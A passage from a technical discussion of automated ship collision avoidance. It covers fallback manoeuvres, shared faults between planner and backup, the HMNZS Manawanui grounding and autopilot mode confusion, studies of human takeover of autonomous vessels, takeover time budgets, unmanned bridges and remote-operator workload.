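None of these suits all three settings, so a designer has to choose a fallback for each leg of the voyage. The choice also depends on the fault. A ship that has lost its cameras can slow down and use radar, but one that has lost its steering cannot hold a course. Before the ship enters a narrow channel, the system should check that it will still have a workable fallback inside, which means applying the filter's condition to the next hour instead of the next few seconds.

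The fallback has to be visible to other crews as well. Under the COLREGs, a drifting ship is still under way and keeps its duties to other vessels. A ship counts as "not under command" only if exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require, and it must then show special lights or shapes. It is debatable whether a ship with a failed planner but a working engine and rudder qualifies.

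### Two drone boats off California, 2025

A US Navy test in July 2025 shows how a disabled vessel can become a hazard to others. According to Reuters journalist David Jeans, one autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another autonomous boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as immobile and adrift, and the other as approaching at high speed. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

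It is unclear why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one, or whether it had detected the other boat at all. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, mentions software issues, communication failures and human error across several incidents, but it does not attribute this collision to any of them and so gives no basis for blaming machine learning.

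A boat that had stopped deliberately as a fallback would have been just as exposed as the stalled one. Once stopped, a ship depends on other vessels to avoid it. An assessor should therefore test both an automated system's ability to stop and its response to a stationary vessel that sends no AIS signal.

### When the planner and the backup share a fault

As with sensors, a backup adds most protection when it fails for different reasons from the planner. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe command in one of every 100 encounters, and in tests the filter misses one unsafe command in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100,000 encounters. But if half of the unsafe commands come from a missing or false track that the filter also uses, the filter will pass all of those. The real rate is then about one in 200 encounters, 500 times the calculated rate.

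This is a common-cause failure: one fault disables several protections together. The table lists some ways it could happen on a ship.

| Shared by planner and backup | What could go wrong | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| List of nearby ships | A missed boat is missing from both | Give the filter its own radar data |
| Own ship's position | Both keep clear of a shoal in the wrong place | Check the position against radar or depth |
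| Model of the hull | Both expect the ship to stop too soon | Measure stopping and turning at several loads |
| Interpretation of the COLREGs | Both turn the wrong way | Have a second team write and test the rules |
| Computer or power supply | Both stop together | Run the backup on separate hardware and power |
| Rudder or engine | Neither can carry out a manoeuvre | Provide a second means of steering or propulsion |

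Complete separation is rarely possible, since most ships have only one main engine. Separation can also introduce new problems. If the filter has its own radar tracker and that tracker tracks a false echo, the ship may turn unnecessarily, perhaps into the path of a real vessel.

A copy of the planner is not an independent backup, because it makes the same mistakes. A backup that uses simple radar rules is cruder, but it may detect a boat that the planner misses, because a boat that looks unusual on camera may still return an ordinary radar echo.

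Testers can measure independence by putting the same fault into the inputs both programs use. They can delete another vessel from the track list, shift the ship's reported position, slow the rudder's response or cut power to one computer, then count how often the backup still keeps the ship safe. Testing the filter only with accurate inputs and deliberately bad commands would miss these faults.

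## People supervising automated navigation

A person can also back up an automated system, but only if they understand what the system is doing. On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping uncharted water off Samoa with 75 people aboard when it stopped responding to its controls. The officers thought its thrusters, the swivelling propeller units that drive and steer the ship, had failed, but the thrusters were working and the ship was on autopilot. It ran onto a reef, and everyone got off safely before it capsized and sank.

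### Thirteen minutes on autopilot

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructs the accident from the ship's voyage data recorder.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The ship is on autopilot, heading towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch tries to turn to starboard, but the ship holds its course |
| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" |
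| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80 per cent power |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer reaches the bridge |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew switch off the autopilot and regain control |

The officers had just over three minutes between the first failed turn and the grounding. When they demanded more power to stop the ship, the thrusters kept pushing it forward, and its speed rose from about 6 knots to more than 10. An alarm on the chart display began sounding at 18:15:20, but nobody mentions it on the recording.

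The first step on the bridge's emergency card for thruster failure was to switch from autopilot to manual control. That would have solved the problem even though the officers had misdiagnosed it, but they did not follow the card. A real thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand, and the officers had been discussing machinery breakdown drills about a minute before the failed turn. Both may have made a breakdown seem the obvious explanation, although the court does not list this among the causes.

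Mode confusion means believing a system is in one mode when it is in another. On Manawanui, the thruster levers would have turned the ship under manual control but not under autopilot. The autopilot was conventional, and the court found no evidence of a steering or control failure.

A collision-avoidance system adds to the things officers can confuse. In the 16-minute crossing, own ship must give way, but a planner that waits until seven minutes before a collision to turn would still be holding course with eight minutes left. From the ship's movement alone, the officer cannot tell whether the planner will turn later, has wrongly classified own ship as the stand-on vessel, or has missed the target.

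Automation bias is a different problem, in which people accept a system's output over other evidence, as Royal Majesty's officers did with their GPS position. Manawanui's officers instead blamed equipment that was working. Telling crews to trust their equipment less might have helped on Royal Majesty but not on Manawanui.

Extra supervisors did not help on Manawanui either. A second officer was on the bridge to oversee safety during the survey but had not completed all the thruster training. The commanding officer arrived 25 seconds after the call, was told that the engines were full astern and the ship was not stopping, and had 39 seconds left. The commanding officer therefore inherited the wrong diagnosis along with the control problem.

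The court named 12 contributory factors, including training, supervision, haste and poor procedures, and deliberately avoided looking for a single root cause. The accident is therefore good evidence that trained seafarers can misread a simple automated system under pressure, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Gamers and navigators take control

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 32 gamers and navigators supervised simulated vessels. Each participant intervened twice. In the first intervention, a handover, the automation detected a critical event and gave the participant control. In the second, a takeover, the participant had to notice the event and take control without being asked.

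The researchers compared gamers with navigators, and varied four other conditions:

- 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring beforehand;
- one or three vessels to supervise;
- 20 or 60 seconds in which to act;
- decision support available or not.

Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had less time or had no decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The length of the monitoring period affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance.

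The results on workload and time are useful because the experiment measured what people did, not what they said they would do. The finding about experience is weaker because the groups were small. If each comparison divided the participants evenly, each group had 16 people, and a test of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. Navigators could therefore be noticeably better than gamers without the experiment detecting it.

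The monitoring result is also hard to apply to a ship. Thirty minutes is a small part of a four-hour watch, and people in an experiment expect something to happen. The takeover always came second, so practice may also have made it easier to notice an event unaided.

*Digital technologies can modify the decision-making process on ship bridges* reports that inexperienced people could also find lawful escape routes in a simulated coastal encounter with several ships in fog. This suggests that some of the skill transfers easily. But avoiding ships on a screen is only part of an officer's job, which also includes recognising a fault like the one Manawanui's crew thought they had.

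### Does explaining a manoeuvre help?

Researchers use "transparency" to mean that a display shows what a system has detected and what it is doing, and "explainability" to mean that it shows why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) studied how transparency affects mental workload, task performance and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) based their display partly on that work and added contrastive explanations, which compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative.

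Their planner gives every possible track a cost, which is the sum of separate costs for collision risk, departure from the COLREGs, changes of course and so on. Let *f* be one of these costs, τ* the chosen track and τ′ the alternative. The display explains the choice with the cost on which the chosen track improves most:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_f\,\bigl[f(\tau') - f(\tau^*)\bigr].$$

Suppose that turning to starboard has a collision penalty of 5 and a course-change penalty of 12, while holding course has penalties of 60 and 0. The turn is better by 55 points on collision risk, so the display might show that it increases the passing distance from zero to 1.1 miles. The display would not show the 12-point penalty for changing course.

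This keeps the explanation short, but gives the officer only a reason to agree. The explanation also relies on the planner's list of targets. If a fishing boat is missing from that list, the display can clearly and accurately compare two tracks that would both hit the boat.

Four mariners with current or past management-level deck officer certificates tested the display. Each watched four video scenarios, accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvres, and rated the explanations. They generally found the explanations useful, especially when several ships were nearby, but were less sure that the display gave enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations increased workload, which Jose and colleagues, citing van de Merwe's study, attribute to the extra information.

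The mariners accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four mariners declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that would break a COLREGs rule. The planner's calculation did not include radio contact, so explaining its costs could not have settled their objection.

| Study | Participants | What it measured |
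|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | Performance when taking control in a simulator |
| Jose and colleagues | Four current or former certificate holders | Ratings, plus accept-or-decline decisions without time pressure |

Jose and colleagues did not test the same proposals without explanations, so their study cannot show whether the explanations changed any decisions. Participants could pause and rewind the videos, and the planner had perfect information about the other vessels. A better test would include some proposals based on a missing or misplaced target, then compare how many licensed officers rejected them in time with and without explanations.

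### A takeover budget

The MASS Code expects supervisors to be ready to take over at all times. Whether they can depends on how long each step of taking over takes. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation after an officer called them. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, and the longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes.

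These are remembered times from a small group of volunteers, not measurements. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that suggest times of about 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room.

The table applies these figures to the worked crossing, assuming that the system needs one minute to confirm the target and half a minute to raise an alert, and that the ship takes one minute to settle on its new course. The attentive officer on the bridge gets half a minute to understand the situation.

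| Step, in minutes | Attentive officer on the bridge | Captain below, average answer | Captain below, longest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise the alert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the controls and understand the situation | 0.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Turn the ship | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5.4** | **12.5** |
| Left if the target appears 16 minutes away | 13 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
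| Left if it appears 4 minutes away | 1 | None, 1.4 short | None, 8.5 short |

With 16 minutes' warning, all three people can prevent the collision. After a 45-degree turn to starboard, the ships would pass about 1.8 miles apart with the officer on the bridge, 1.4 miles with the average captain and half a mile with the slowest captain. Only the first two distances meet the Nautical Institute's guideline for restricted waters, and none meets its guideline for the open sea.

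With four minutes' warning, the officer on the bridge can still act, but even a 90-degree turn leaves only a quarter of a mile between the ships. The average captain, coming from below, would understand the situation about 24 seconds after the collision. A ship that depends on someone coming from below must therefore handle late detections by itself.

The time allowed for the officer on the bridge is also optimistic, because it assumes that the officer understands the situation correctly. On Manawanui, the officers were at the controls throughout but took nearly 13 minutes from the first failed turn to realise that the autopilot was on.

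### Four ways to share the watch

The same collision-avoidance software can need very different evidence depending on who is watching.

| Arrangement | What the person can catch | What skill may erode | What must work without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory aid with a full watch | A boat missing from the display, or a poor proposal | Judging an encounter without the aid | Very little, provided the officer keeps a proper lookout |
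| System that steers under watch | A missed boat or wrong turn, if the officer notices in time | Timing turns and handling the ship | Steering until the officer intervenes, and a clear display of who has control |
| Empty bridge in open ocean | Problems that trigger an early enough alarm | Keeping track of traffic over a whole watch | Lookout, detection of system limits, and avoidance of late-detected targets |
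| One shore operator for several ships | Slow problems, if they do not all happen together | Ship-handling and sensing trouble from motion or sound | Each ship's collision avoidance, including when the operator is busy or the link fails |

With an advisory aid, officers looking out from the bridge provide an independent check only if they also look for ships that the display doesn't show. Operators could measure this in a simulator by leaving a visible boat off the display and recording when officers notice it.

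When the system steers, the officer also has to decide how long to wait for it to turn. A company could settle this in advance by telling officers to take control if the system has not begun its turn by a set time, such as 12 minutes before a predicted collision.

### Leaving the bridge empty

In June 2026, the classification society ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Avikus, the maker of HiNAS Control, agreed to study a "Conditional Unmanned Bridge" for a 325,000-tonne-class ore carrier. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the crew would leave the bridge unattended only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passages.

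Polaris will use data from real crew operations to work out human response times, while Avikus will define what the navigation system has to do. Hyundai will look at changes to the ship's design, and ABS will review safety and identify conflicts with current regulations. One likely conflict is with the lookout duty in Rule 5 of the COLREGs.

According to the announcement, the industry widely regards the concept as the most realistic near-term form of autonomous shipping. The Maritime Executive's *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge* credits the same text to ABS, a party to the agreement, so this is not an independent assessment. The agreement contains no test results.

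Open ocean has advantages for such a system because traffic is usually light, a large ship can appear on radar long before it comes close, and there is often room to turn. Wróbel and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer can rest and responds when an alarm sounds.

If an unlit boat appears four minutes ahead, it is already too late to call the captain. A boat that the sensors miss triggers no alarm, and if the bridge is empty, nobody is there who might spot it by eye. Polaris's response times can therefore show when a handover is feasible, but justifying an empty bridge also requires evidence about objects the sensors miss.

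### One operator for several ships

Man and Persson describe how remote operations centres for ferries would move operators from direct control to supervision, possibly of several vessels at once. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between operators who review information from the ship and decide whether to intervene, and operators who wait for a help request from the system. The second arrangement gives operators time to supervise more ships, but it relies on each ship's system detecting its own problems.

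Suppose each ship needs help for 15 minutes in every 10 hours, or 2.5 per cent of the time, and that the ships' problems are independent. If one operator supervises three ships, there is about a 5 per cent chance that when one ship calls for help, another already needs it. With ten ships, the chance is about 20 per cent.

Those figures are too low if one event affects several ships. Fog, satellite jamming or a software update can trigger requests for help from every ship in an area within minutes. An operator who takes five minutes to understand each ship's situation needs 15 minutes for three ships. If the third ship were in the worked crossing, with the same minute and a half for detection and alerting, the operator would be ready half a minute after the collision.

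Veitch and colleagues found that performance fell with only three ships, which supports a low limit on the number of ships but doesn't establish what it should be. The right limit depends on how often ships alert the supervisor, how much warning they give, and what they do if nobody responds. A company should therefore test its limit with several simultaneous problems, as well as on an average shift.

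### The human-error statistic

The usual argument for giving automation the lead role relies on the estimate, quoted earlier, that human error causes 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. Zhang and colleagues took this range from two earlier publications, not from their own review. Its meaning depends on what the original investigators counted as human error.

The Manawanui accident shows why the definition of human error matters. The court described the direct cause as a series of human errors, so the accident would count towards the percentage of accidents attributed to human error. But the errors involved an autopilot, and the contributory factors included training and procedures that the officers on the bridge did not control. An accident partly caused by people misunderstanding automation could therefore be used to argue for more automation.

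Even a correct figure for the percentage of collisions caused by human error would not show how much automation would reduce collisions. Suppose ships have 100 collisions in 100,000 serious encounters, and human error causes 90 of them. A system that prevents all 90 but causes a collision in one of every 1,000 encounters would add 100, raising the total to 110.

A better argument for automation than this statistic is that a program can check every detected target continuously, does not get tired, and can start an early turn while the captain is still on the way to the bridge. In Wróbel and colleagues' survey, captains most often named collision avoidance as the most stressful reason for being called to the bridge, and the researchers suggest that officers may be calling too late. Requiring a person to approve each turn can use up time that an automated system could have spent turning.

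The opposing argument is that people are bad at supervising reliable systems. Their attention drifts when they have nothing to do, and the system is likely to leave them the hardest encounters. Officers who rarely avoid traffic themselves also get little practice for those encounters. Veitch and colleagues did not find a large effect after 30 minutes, but their results don't rule one out after months of uneventful watches.

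Some simple arithmetic shows when a supervisor helps. Let *p* be the chance that the system would cause a collision in a serious encounter, *c* the chance that the supervisor prevents such a collision, and *w* the chance that the supervisor turns an otherwise safe encounter into a collision. The supervisor adds safety if

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)w < p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w < \frac{pc}{1-p}.$$

If the system fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of failures, one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision, leaving aside any the supervisor causes. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, but the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 20 per cent of them, the rate falls to one in 12,500, a reduction of only a fifth.

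The supervisor's own mistakes also matter more as the system improves. In the first case, the supervisor makes the ship safer on balance if they intervene harmfully in fewer than about nine in 10,000 encounters. In the second, the limit is about two in 100,000. These figures are invented, but an assessor needs real estimates of all three quantities before counting a supervisor as a safeguard.

When the system has a clear track and a lawful manoeuvre, it should turn early without waiting for approval, and the officer should be able to stop it. The officer adds most by using information the system lacks, such as the sight of a boat through the window or a radio call from another crew. An officer who watches only the system's list of targets will often miss anything the system has failed to detect.

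### Alerts, displays and practice

An alert has to come early enough for the slowest person the ship relies on. In the worked crossing, a 45-degree turn gives a 2-mile passing distance only if the ship is on its new course about 15 minutes before the ships would collide. If an average captain has to come from below, the system must detect the target about 20 minutes before the collision point, at a range of 7 miles. For the slowest captain in the survey, those figures rise to 27 minutes and nearly 10 miles. A ship that can't detect small craft that far away can't rely on the captain to avoid them.

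The system should also alert the supervisor before it reaches its limits. Suppose the cameras need 2 miles of visibility. Visibility is now 5 miles, and fog is reducing it by a mile every five minutes. An alert at 2 miles gives the supervisor no time to prepare, while an alert at 4 miles gives 10 minutes. Some early alerts will be unnecessary because the fog clears, so designers have to test whether crews start to ignore them.

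When captains recalled their most stressful calls to the bridge, they rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 cases, but the bridge alarms and messages as effective in only 18. More alarms will not be enough for an automated handover. It should provide what a good officer would mention first: which vessel is the problem, how much time is left, what the ship is doing now, and why the system needs help.

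The display should also show the next planned manoeuvre and when it will begin, so the officer can tell a late turn from a missed target. It should show uncertainty where it affects the decision, for example by drawing the range of positions a target could reach instead of one line. Jose and colleagues' results suggest offering longer explanations on request, because officers may not need them in a simple crossing.

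The Manawanui case also suggests that if an officer moves a lever that cannot steer the ship in the current mode, the system should indicate this at once, next to the lever. Designers could go further and let a firm movement switch the ship to manual control, much as pressing the brake turns off cruise control in a car. They would need to prevent accidental switching and make the change of mode obvious.

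Crews should practise takeovers without knowing when one is coming or what has gone wrong. The exercises should include real thruster failures, missed vessels and an autopilot left on, because a crew that expects a breakdown may never check which mode the system is in. Assessors should record whether the manoeuvre was safe as well as how quickly the officer responded. By the rule of thumb given earlier, 60 independent takeovers without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent for the range of people and situations tested. Officers also need regular watches in which they avoid traffic themselves, so that emergencies are not the only hard encounters they handle.

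Finally, a remote operations centre needs a workload limit that it can enforce during a shift. If an operator is helping one ship, the centre should transfer the operator's other ships to a colleague or keep them out of waters where they are likely to need help. When neither is possible, the ships already at sea must be able to stay safe until the operator is free.
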